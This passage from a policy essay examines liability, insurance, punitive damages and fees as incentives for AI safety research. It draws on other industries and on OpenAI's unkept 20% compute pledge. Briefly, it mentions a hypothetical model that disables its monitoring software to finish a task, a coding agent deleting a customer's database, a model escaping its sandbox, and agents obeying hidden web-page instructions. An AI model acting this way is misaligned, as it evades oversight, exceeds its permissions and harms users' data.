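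In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a version for AI. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. They alone would be liable, up to a cap, and they would have to carry insurance. Making one party responsible reduces litigation and stops insurers from having to reserve money for several companies over the same accident. But a business that deploys a model recklessly would have less to lose. Trout accepts this because he thinks developers can usually prevent such accidents more cheaply than those businesses can, particularly as models come to act with less human control.

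A cap makes the risk easier to insure by limiting the worst case, and it also changes the value of research to the developer. The table below uses the $500 billion developer and the $5 billion programme that cuts the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.2 percentage points. It counts only damages and assumes that premiums fall with the risk.

| Rule | Most that the developer and its insurer pay | Value of the research to the developer |
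|---|---|---|
| Full payment, if it were possible | $5 trillion | $10 billion |
| No cap and no insurance | $500 billion | $1 billion |
| No cap, with $20 billion of insurance | $520 billion | $1.04 billion |
| $200 billion cap | $200 billion | $400 million |
| $20 billion cap | $20 billion | $40 million |

Either cap weakens this developer's incentive. For the $2 billion start-up, a $20 billion cap with matching insurance would raise the value of the same reduction in risk from $4 million to $40 million. Trout recognises that the cap has to be well above what the liable companies could pay by themselves. A cap near the limit of today's insurance would meet that condition for start-ups, but it would greatly reduce what Google could have to pay.

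Trout also argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion wouldn't produce more safety work, because developers would cut back their activity rather than take more care. This may be right if the useful precautions are cheap, but it is wrong in the example, where the $5 billion programme becomes worth funding only once the developer stands to lose $2.5 trillion. Nobody knows whether alignment research offers many expensive programmes that would reliably reduce the risk.

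The cap also leaves victims to bear any damage above it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) make this point about nuclear power in *Catastrophic Liability*, where a cap limits what the industry pays but not how much damage an accident can do. They also think AI companies should be liable for misuse of their systems, just as nuclear operators remain liable when outsiders exploit poor security.

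The nuclear regime shows how much an insurer can demand. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. A mutual that insures nuclear utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

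An AI insurer with similar powers could require regular testing by outsiders, detailed records of what a model did, limits on what it may do without approval and a plan for shutting it down. It could also make cover conditional on a research programme. Nuclear inspectors, however, know a good deal about what makes a reactor safe, and less is known about AI systems. An inspector at an AI laboratory could check that the programme existed and had staff, but would find it much harder to tell whether it was reducing the risk.

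### When no court is left to hear the case

Insurance can't help if the disaster kills everyone, or does so much damage that courts stop working. Weil proposes to charge developers for such risks earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Courts normally award these damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would use them to make a developer pay for a catastrophe its conduct risked but didn't cause.

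In the AXRP interview, he imagines a system that does limited harm in a way that could have gone much worse. Its release had a 0.01% chance of killing a million people, or 100 expected deaths, and a 0.0001% chance of wiping out humanity, or 8,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so the developer had imposed about $81 billion of expected harm on the public, nearly all of it from the extinction risk.

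A court would then spread that sum over the cases it can hear. Suppose a release creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Suppose it also has a 10% chance of causing a related accident that does $50 million of damage and leads to a lawsuit. The punitive award in that lawsuit has to be $10 billion for the developer to expect, at the time of release, to pay $1 billion, because the developer has only a 10% chance of facing it.

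Weil would also adjust the award according to how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. He asks whether a developer that worked hard to prevent this kind of accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. If a model disabled its monitoring software to finish a task, the answer may well be yes, and the award should be large. The answer is probably no for a chatbot that misquoted a refund policy.

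This adjustment matters for research. In the example, research that halved both the chance of the accident and the chance of the catastrophe would save the developer $500 million in expected punitive damages. A patch that halved only the chance of the accident should save it nothing, because the award in each remaining case should double to $20 billion. But if juries kept awarding $10 billion, the patch would also save $500 million, and developers would have good reason to suppress the warning signs without reducing the underlying danger.

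The scheme also depends on warning signs. If the chance of a related accident were 0.1% instead of 10%, the award would have to be $1 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil's proposal therefore works best for dangers that often cause small accidents. It would do little about a model that behaved well until it could cause a catastrophe.

American law is another obstacle. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they allow punitive damages, so a developer that had taken reasonable care would owe none. A legislature could change that rule, but not the constitutional limit on the size of awards. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will be valid. The $10 billion award is 200 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $450 million, which would cut the developer's expected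 payment from $1 billion to $45 million. In 1993 the Court upheld a much higher ratio, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. But in 2007 it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who weren't part of the case.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that related accidents may be hard to identify and that juries' estimates would be erratic. A developer might decide that spending on good lawyers was a safer investment than spending on research. Weil argues that juries can be wrong in individual cases as long as they aren't biased overall, because developers' incentives depend on the payment they expect. This is less reassuring when awards are close to the limit of what a company can pay. If juries were equally likely to award $2 billion or $18 billion, the average award would be $10 billion,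 but a company that could pay at most $10 billion would expect to pay $6 billion.

Trout proposes instead that the government charge each developer a fee before it trains a large model. The fee would equal the expected harm from disasters too large to insure. In the $5 trillion example, it would be $50 billion a year without the research and $40 billion with it, so spending $5 billion on the research would cut the fee by $10 billion. Because the developer would pay in advance, neither bankruptcy nor the absence of a court would weaken the incentive. Trout suggests spending some of the money on safety research.

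The American government used to charge nuclear operators for a similar promise to cover losses, but it based the fee on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. Trout would base the fee for AI on a survey of experts, including developers. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict the others' answers. Experts would earn the most for answers that proved more common than the group had predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to be honest does best by being honest too.

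The survey may encourage experts to answer honestly, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. If their estimates ranged from 0.001% to 10%, the fee in the example could be anywhere from $50 million to $500 billion. Research would lower the fee only if the experts could agree that the research had worked. The fee is close to the risk tax that Weil considers too hard to set.

### Harm that nobody can trace

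When a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's database in 2025, there was little doubt about the cause. Other cases will be harder to trace. A criminal may use several models to plan an attack, or an agent may follow instructions hidden on a web page that has changed by the time anyone investigates. If a business's product causes harm, it may be unclear whether the underlying model failed or the business set it up badly. Trout and colleagues say investigators often can't tell without proper technical records.

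Liability gives a developer less incentive to do safety research when victims can't prove their cases. If they can trace only a quarter of accidents to the developer, research that would otherwise save it $1 billion in damages saves it $250 million. When no one is clearly responsible for a harm, such as the slow decline of local newspapers, liability provides almost no incentive.

Better records would help, and a law or an insurer could require developers to keep them. Kierans and colleagues argue that developers disclose too little about their testing and safety practices for outsiders to establish who is responsible. But records can also be used against the company that keeps them. Trout and colleagues describe how companies and their insurers sometimes respond to a cyberattack by bringing in lawyers rather than safety engineers, and hide what the investigation finds. Strict liability reduces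 this problem because a developer is liable whether or not it was careful, but its records can still be used to show that its model caused the harm.

A court could also presume that the developer caused the harm unless the developer shows otherwise, as the EU's new directive sometimes allows. This helps victims who have no access to the developer's systems, but it also makes developers pay for some harm that other people caused, which research on their own models wouldn't prevent. Alternatively, a court that knew developers were held liable for only one in four of the harms they caused could multiply the damages by four. But courts would rarely know that fraction, and in the largest cases the developer couldn't pay.

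### Damages that arrive years later

Research has to start long before the accident it might prevent, and a large lawsuit can take years after that. The executives who set the research budget may have left by then. Suppose a programme would save $1 billion in damages ten years from now. A company that requires a 10% yearly return on its investments would value that saving at about $386 million today, and a start-up whose investors want 25% would value it at about $107 million.

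Competition makes developers focus even more on the short term. Trout points out that a start-up that falls behind its rivals may lose its investors and have to close or sell itself, which is a more urgent danger to its managers than a lawsuit in the 2030s. Courts can add interest to damages, which partly offsets the effect of the delay for a company that expects to survive long enough to pay.

Insurance premiums and government fees deal with the delay directly, because the developer pays them every year. But they must also reflect what is known about the latest models. According to Trout and colleagues, claims data can take a year or more to affect insurers' prices, while the length of tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months. An insurer that relied on past claims would be pricing models that developers had already replaced. Trout and colleagues therefore want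 insurers to base prices on current tests. These tests work better for faults that testers know how to look for than for dangers that haven't appeared yet.

### Executives who expect no disaster

Liability gives a developer no incentive to take precautions if it sees no risk. Trout argues that the most successful companies are likely to be those that underestimate the danger most, because they move faster and spend less on precautions.

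Under compulsory insurance, an executive who puts the chance of a disaster at zero still has to pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate. If the insurer puts the chance at 1% a year, $20 billion of cover would cost at least $200 million a year. Research that convinced the insurer the chance was 0.8% would save $40 million of that, whatever the executive believed.

Insurers make mistakes too. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Trout reviewed how insurers had priced past catastrophes and found that they did reasonably well with dangers they had recognised and very badly with those they hadn't considered. Cyber insurance stayed profitable in 2017 despite the NotPetya attack,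 which cost insurers about $3 billion. But terrorism cover largely disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because insurers hadn't charged for a loss on that scale.

Many AI executives don't think the risk is zero. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2023 that there was a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Someone with that view may still race ahead if he believes a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. A $200 million premium would be easier still to absorb, since Anthropic was spending more than that every two days on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

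## Has liability led to safety research in other industries?

Companies in several older industries have paid heavily for harm their products caused, or for defending themselves in court. Some responded with safer designs, while others delayed new products or left the market. There is little evidence on how liability affected research. In their review, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, the economists Galasso and Luo (2019) knew of only two statistical studies linking liability to innovation, including their own.

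### Liability costs and research budgets

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s. It estimated that liability costs, at their average level, raised research and development (R&D) as a share of sales by 15%, for example from 2% to 2.3%. The effect was positive at low and moderate liability costs but negative at very high ones. It was also stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the growing importance of lawsuits over faulty designs at the time.

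Comparing liability costs with R&D can't easily separate cause from effect. Inventive companies may attract more lawsuits because their products are new, in which case liability and research would rise together even if liability caused none of the research. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, reports that industries with many patents or rapid technological change have high liability costs relative to their sales. He thinks this is because courts are hard on new technology, though he accepts that the causes are difficult to sort out. The R&D figures also cover everything a company develops, so they include work on making an engine faster as well as work on making it safer.

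Galasso and Luo's earlier 2017 study comes closer to isolating the effect of liability. They compared American states that limited doctors' malpractice liability with states that didn't, and found that medical device patents fell significantly after the limits were introduced. Doctors who expect to pay for their mistakes have more reason to want equipment that prevents them, so liability may create a market for safer equipment. But this study also counted all device patents, not just those that made devices safer.

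Viscusi is pessimistic about the liability system as a whole. He cites Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who linked state laws limiting liability to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. Their result covers all non-motor-vehicle accidents and doesn't show whether research played any role.

If the pattern Viscusi and Moore found holds for AI, liability for everyday faults, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, might well increase research. Their data are a poor guide to catastrophes, because insurers could estimate the manufacturers' liability costs from past claims, and there are none for a $5 trillion AI disaster. The negative effect on research at very high costs suggests that a developer facing such a bill might cut back its products instead of making them safer.

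### What lawsuits did to device makers

More direct evidence comes from companies that were sued. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) follows 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. It examines mass litigation, in which American federal courts handle many similar claims together, and the new products that the companies submitted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

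The litigation lasted about seven years on average. While it was under way, a defendant was about 40% less likely to submit a new product in the category under dispute. Competitors in the same category also became less likely to, but by a smaller amount. The decline didn't spread to other categories and ended soon after the litigation did. The companies' patenting never slowed.

The devices companies introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than the earlier ones. Galasso and Luo checked this by looking at how often problem reports involved deaths or injuries and by searching patent texts for work on safety. This is the best evidence from any of these industries that suing the maker of a dangerous product leads to safer products. The patents suggest that some of the work went beyond known precautions, although a patent can cover a very small improvement.

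The harm in these cases was frequent, and victims could usually trace it to a particular device. Manufacturers and hospitals report deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which puts most reports in a public database. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA also collected reports on 100 product categories in a separate system that it didn't disclose. Galasso and Luo used this difference to show that public information about accidents significantly affects how likely companies are to be sued. If AI developers can keep their incidents private, liability will probably put less pressure on them too.

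Litigation can also delay a safer design. In some states, claimants can use a change to a product as evidence that the original was defective, so lawyers advise companies to think carefully before redesigning a product during a lawsuit. An AI developer that retrained its model after an accident could face the same problem wherever the claimant has to prove a defect. If the developer had to pay for the harm whether or not the model was defective, it would have less to lose by fixing the model quickly.

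### Safer scanners after publicised overdoses

In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. The hospital had set up the scanner wrongly. The case received wide coverage, and the *New York Times* went on to publish more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied how the equipment makers responded.

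Galasso and Luo compared eight patent categories for reducing or controlling radiation with 132 categories for other features of the same kinds of machine. After the overdoses, patenting in the safety categories was about 110% higher than if it had followed the same trend as the rest. This increase amounts to only about 14 extra patents a year across all eight categories. The estimates were lower when they compared the safety patents with patents for other medical equipment. Most were between 56% and 87%, and a strict test that excluded every company active in both groups found a 36% increase.

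Some of the new safety features were simple, such as a display of the dose and an alarm when it exceeded a limit. Others relied on iterative reconstruction, which starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step, and can cut the radiation dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known about the method since the 1970s but had set it aside because it took about 45 minutes to produce one slice of a scan, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method. Computers had become much faster by 2009, but iterative reconstruction was still slower than the standard method and at first gave images that radiologists found artificial. After the overdoses, manufacturers invested heavily in improving it, and just over half of the new CT systems offered it.

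The manufacturers had therefore made an old idea practical, which took research but no fundamental discovery. AI developers may have similar ideas, such as safety techniques that work but make a model slower or less useful. Public alarm could lead them to develop these techniques further. It is less clear that alarm would lead them to solve an alignment problem for which nobody has a promising method.

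Liability doesn't explain much of the improvement in scanner safety. The FDA found that the manufacturers hadn't broken its rules and that the scanners wouldn't have caused overdoses if hospitals had used them as specified. Galasso and Luo attribute the research to demand from buyers. High-radiation scans fell by about 20% relative to other imaging, while hospitals and clinics became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Some hospitals may have wanted safer scanners partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The manufacturers' fear of lawsuits is a weaker explanation, because their legal risk depended largely on industry standards that required alarms and displays but not iterative reconstruction.

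CT scans were common, with more than 62 million in the United States in 2006, and the machines measured the dose. Overdoses could therefore be traced, although the Los Angeles hospital took about a year to disclose its mistake. It would be much harder to link a cancer to a scan done many years earlier.

Buyers in the CT market had a strong reason to pay for safety because their own patients were at risk. A business that uses a coding agent has a similar reason to pay for one that won't delete its database, but little reason to pay extra for a model that is less useful to terrorists. If the harm would fall on outsiders, liability would have to create the pressure for safety that customers created in the CT market.

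Galasso and Luo also set out a mathematical model in which fear of a product leads companies to invest more in safer versions and less in riskier ones. Total innovation is likely to rise if science already allows much safer products than those on sale, and to fall if existing products are nearly as safe as science allows. Nobody knows how much safer current science could make today's AI models. If it could make them much safer, the CT case is encouraging, but if not, developers may respond mainly by cancelling products.

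### Suppliers that stopped selling

Liability had a very different effect on companies that made materials for medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products began to break up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied the polymer.

According to Galasso and Luo, DuPont faced 651 lawsuits. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars.

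DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same after patients brought similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and they gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the rest demanded that implant makers agree to cover the suppliers' legal costs and prove they had enough insurance to do so.

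Galasso and Luo used 46,645 medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 to measure how the shortage of materials affected innovation. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the products had failed. Patenting of the remaining implants still fell by 36% after 1990 relative to other medical devices. The fall was larger among American companies than among foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials outside the United States. This suggests that the shortage mattered more than any loss of confidence among patients.

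The suppliers' own research hardly changed. Galasso and Luo found that patenting of the affected polymers didn't fall, even at DuPont, and didn't rise significantly. The suppliers sold the same materials to many industries and knew little about how a particular implant worked, so leaving the market was much cheaper than learning how to make implants safe. Jaw implants had failed often, and patients could trace their injuries to the device, but the lawsuits targeted a company with little control over the implants' design.

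In 1998 Congress exempted most suppliers of implant materials from liability, provided they had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting recovered within four or five years. Galasso and Luo treat this as suggestive evidence that the exemption led to the recovery, because implant makers had also been finding other suppliers. They roughly estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, without fully accounting for any injuries the devices would have caused.

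Rising liability costs also led ten of the thirteen companies making vaccines against five serious childhood diseases to leave the market, Viscusi notes in an encyclopedia article. In 1986 Congress limited the remaining companies' liability and set up a compensation scheme that doesn't require victims to prove fault.

Galasso and Luo think AI suppliers could withdraw in a similar way, since large companies supply general-purpose technology to many start-ups that couldn't pay for a serious accident. In Tsoy's model of the AI supply chain, it makes little difference which company is liable because the companies can adjust their prices. The implant suppliers mostly didn't adjust theirs, because negotiating a separate contract with every customer would have cost more than the sales were worth and nobody could agree on how large the risk was. An AI developer might likewise stop serving small medical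 companies if it became liable for everything they built.

Frontier AI developers would find it harder to withdraw completely. DuPont could stop supplying polymers for implants and lose almost nothing, but AI models are the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These companies also know far more about their models than their customers do, and some faults would be present in every market where a model is used. Liability is therefore more likely to lead to research in AI than it was among polymer suppliers, at least for faults in the model itself.

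### The research money after Deepwater Horizon

The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in April 2010 caused the largest offshore oil spill in American history. The spill led to two separate research funds of $500 million each.

BP, which had hired the Deepwater Horizon rig, promised to fund one of the research programmes itself. It announced the $500 million on 24 May 2010, while the well was still leaking and the government was threatening to take over the response, according to *BP vows $500 mln to study impact of oil spill* (2010). *From Disaster to Understanding*, a history of the programme, describes BP's decision as voluntary. The money was to last ten years, and an independent board chose projects on their scientific merit. Most of them studied where the oil and the chemicals used to disperse it had gone and what harm they had done.

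The other fund came from criminal settlements. BP agreed in November 2012 to pay $4 billion, including $350 million for a research programme at the National Academy of Sciences, according to *National Academy of Sciences to run environmental program from BP settlement* (Physics Today, 2013). Transocean, which operated the rig, contributed another $150 million from a $1.4 billion settlement in January 2013. About 9% of the two settlements went to the programme. The federal government asked for the programme, according to the National Academies' *Who We Are*, and its purposes include making offshore drilling safer and protecting people and the environment. The companies have no say in how the money is spent.

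The programme was designed to last 30 years and began slowly. By the end of 2015, about three years after the settlements, the National Academies had received $95 million and spent about $13 million.

BP made its promise under political pressure after the accident, and the Academy's money was part of a criminal punishment, so neither fund shows a company paying for research to reduce the damages it expects to owe. Companies drilling in the Gulf were already strictly liable for clean-up costs under the Oil Pollution Act, but two funds set up after one disaster can't show how much safety research that rule had encouraged beforehand.

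Both funds paid for research, though BP's went mostly to understanding the damage rather than preventing another blowout. They also supported work by outside researchers that the whole industry could use, which a single company would have had little reason to fund. The harm was easy to trace to one well, and oil spills were a familiar danger, although one this large was rare.

After a serious AI accident, prosecutors could demand a similar payment, which might support useful alignment research. But a fund that took about three years to spend its first $13 million would be far too slow for AI, because developers might have replaced the model that caused the accident several times by then. The money would also come too late for the people the accident harmed.

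The device makers and the scanner manufacturers improved their products after injuries had shown them what to fix. Nuclear insurers demand precautions before an accident, but engineers already understand most of those precautions. This reliance on past injuries and existing knowledge matters most for AI disasters that have no precedent. To find a hidden fault before it caused such a disaster, an AI developer would have to pay for research with no injuries to guide it and no past claims to indicate what the research was worth.

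## What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute, and can such a pledge be enforced?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute for research on a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone, though no court or regulator required it to. People who knew the work say the team OpenAI set up for this research never received close to that amount, while OpenAI says it is keeping its promise. Both accounts could be true because the promise was vaguely worded.

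### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the promise in *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023. A new Superalignment team aimed to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

OpenAI hoped to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. Leike wrote on Twitter that 20% of compute "is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

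OpenAI worded the commitment in two ways. Early in the announcement, it said it was dedicating 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Later, it said the 20% would be spread over four years and would go toward solving superintelligence alignment. It called the Superalignment team its chief bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

The words "to date" limit the promise to compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It is unclear whether chips it had ordered but not received counted as secured. OpenAI also didn't say how much compute it would provide each year, what share the new team would get, or how anyone outside the company could check whether it kept the promise.

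### What the team received

The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) drew on interviews with about six people who knew the team's work. All of them said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received a share of the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused.

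One of these people told Kahn that nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in every year, or 5% a year for four years. It could also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years, with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. Without a yearly figure, the team couldn't accuse the company of missing a target.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023. That month Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but the staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. In both accounts, the team's compute depended on how well its leaders could bargain inside the company.

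The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

A 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share at about 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware, according to a summary in the newsletter Tech Brew. This agrees with Leike's posts and with what Kahn's sources told him, so there is strong evidence that the team received far less than 20%. There is much less evidence about how much compute OpenAI's other safety teams used.

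### What OpenAI says now

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Later in 2024, a group of US senators asked whether the company would honour the commitment. OpenAI replied that it had promised to devote at least 20% of the compute it had secured to AI safety over several years, that this had always covered safety work across the whole company, and that it was still upholding the promise. It didn't tell the senators how much compute it had used so far.

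OpenAI is right that the announcement didn't reserve all the compute for one team. But the compute's stated purpose was superintelligence alignment, which is much narrower than AI safety. In the same announcement, OpenAI said its work on making products such as ChatGPT safer was in addition to this. If that work counts towards the 20%, the promise is much easier to keep.

Events in 2026 show how much the broader reading of the pledge could include. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that in August OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. The company said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. The resemblance to the 2023 figure is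 a coincidence. Such monitoring would probably count as safety work across the company, even though it can catch a model misbehaving without necessarily teaching anyone how to align the next one.

Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". But in September he said in a television interview that the company was pacing its progress and sometimes chose not to train a model, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Neither remark commits OpenAI to an amount of research. The pledge's four years end in July 2027, and until then the company can answer any complaint by saying that the rest of the compute is still to come.

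### How quickly the promised share shrinks

A fixed amount of compute becomes a small share of the total when the total grows quickly. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, roughly tripling each year. Twenty per cent of the 2023 capacity is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 capacity.

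The table below shows the promised compute as a share of all the compute OpenAI had each year, under different readings of the promise. It assumes that the chips OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 supplied 100 units of compute a year, and that the company's total then tripled annually to 300, 900 and 2,700 units.

| What OpenAI promised | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
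| 20% of its total compute in each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 units a year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 5 units a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

The reading in the top row would require 40 times as much compute as either of the bottom two. Many people understood the promise this way, although the words "to date" are hard to reconcile with that reading. If chips on order counted as secured, the amounts would be larger. For example, if orders brought the mid-2023 total to 300 units, the promise in the second row would rise to 60 units a year, or 2.2% of the total in the fourth year.

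Growth in OpenAI's compute doesn't explain why the Superalignment team received so little. When the team closed in May 2024, OpenAI's total would have been about two and a half times its mid-2023 level, so 20 units a year would still have been about 8% of the total. *The New Yorker*'s estimate of 1–2% is well below that and much closer to the readings in the bottom two rows, under which OpenAI would have owed hardly anything in the first year.

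Monitoring alone could use up the promised compute by the fourth year. If only a tenth of OpenAI's 2,700 units were used for work that needed the new monitoring, a 20% overhead would be 54 units. That is more than the 20 units in the second row, and none of it would have to go to research.

### Suing over a broken promise

American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if the other side gave or promised something in return. OpenAI made its promise to the public, and nobody gave it anything in exchange.

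Courts sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice, a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The best claimant would be a researcher who turned down another job because OpenAI had promised the team so much compute. OpenAI made that promise and invited researchers to apply in the same announcement. But a court would probably award lost pay rather than order the company to provide the compute. It would also have to decide which row of the table describes what OpenAI promised.

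Evidence would also be hard to get. The people who know how much compute a team received are its members and managers, and Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares. At the time, OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never enforced this term and would remove it.

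A developer could instead sign a contract with a university, a charity or a government agency. The contract could state how many chip-hours the developer owes each year and what it would pay if it fell short. American courts refuse to enforce agreed damages that look like a punishment, so a sensible amount would be the price of renting the missing compute elsewhere. The other party could then sue over a definite shortfall and use the money to rent that compute.

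### Deceiving consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive statements even where there was no contract. It asks whether a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and whether it mattered to their choices. A promise can be deceptive if the company never meant to keep it.

The compute pledge fits this test poorly. OpenAI may have meant what it said in July 2023 and changed its priorities when chips ran short. Also, few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker divides chips among research teams. The FTC would have an easier case against a company that falsely claimed its model had passed a safety test.

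In October 2026, CBS News reported a confirmed FTC investigation of both companies for possible violations of consumer protection law, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Research budgets don't seem to be the main concern, but a company's answer about safeguards could well include what it had promised to spend on them.

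The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can impose an order, often as part of a settlement, and seek heavy penalties if the company later breaks it. Facebook accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated that order. An order requiring a developer to report its safety compute every year would be far easier to enforce than the original pledge, although the FTC would first need to prove a deception or persuade the company to settle.

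California has a more direct rule. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that wrote a compute pledge into its plan would therefore be legally required to keep it, but could change the plan later if it published its reasons. The penalty is also small, since a developer that withheld $100 million of compute and paid the full $1 million for a single violation would still be $99 million better off.

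### Investors and the stock market

Investors can sue a company if they bought shares because of a false statement and lost money when the truth came out. A broken compute pledge may not cost them anything, because the company can use the chips for its products, which might make the shares more valuable. Investors would have a stronger claim if the missing research led to an accident and the share price fell, but by then the harm would have happened, and any damages would go to the investors.

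A stock market listing would increase OpenAI's legal risk if it made false claims about the promise. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for important false statements in its registration document even if it believed them and took care to check them, which makes the rule close to strict liability. OpenAI hasn't listed yet. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Altman has delayed the sale until the company can "make confident safety decisions". If OpenAI stated in its registration document that it had kept the 20% promise, it would need records to support the claim, but its lawyers would more likely advise it to leave the promise out.

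OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, shareholders can sue if the directors fail to do this. Before a listing, shareholders must together own at least 2% of the shares to sue, a stake worth about $28 billion at the valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion that Basu reports OpenAI was seeking. After a listing, shares worth $2 million would be enough. Even then, a court would be unlikely to tell the directors how much compute they must give safety research to meet their duty.

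### Conditions from state attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise how charities use their assets. When it restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Both agreed, subject to conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider the company's mission ahead of shareholders' returns.

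These conditions are easier to enforce than a public pledge because an attorney general can take OpenAI to court over them. But they set no minimum for safety research, in money or compute. The committee could block a dangerous model and still have no say over how many chips the alignment researchers received.

The attorneys general could have asked for a minimum in 2025, when OpenAI badly wanted the restructuring to go ahead. They have less leverage now. The method also depends on the developer being controlled by a charity, as OpenAI is for historical reasons, so it wouldn't work for Google or Meta.

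### Promises that are harder to drop

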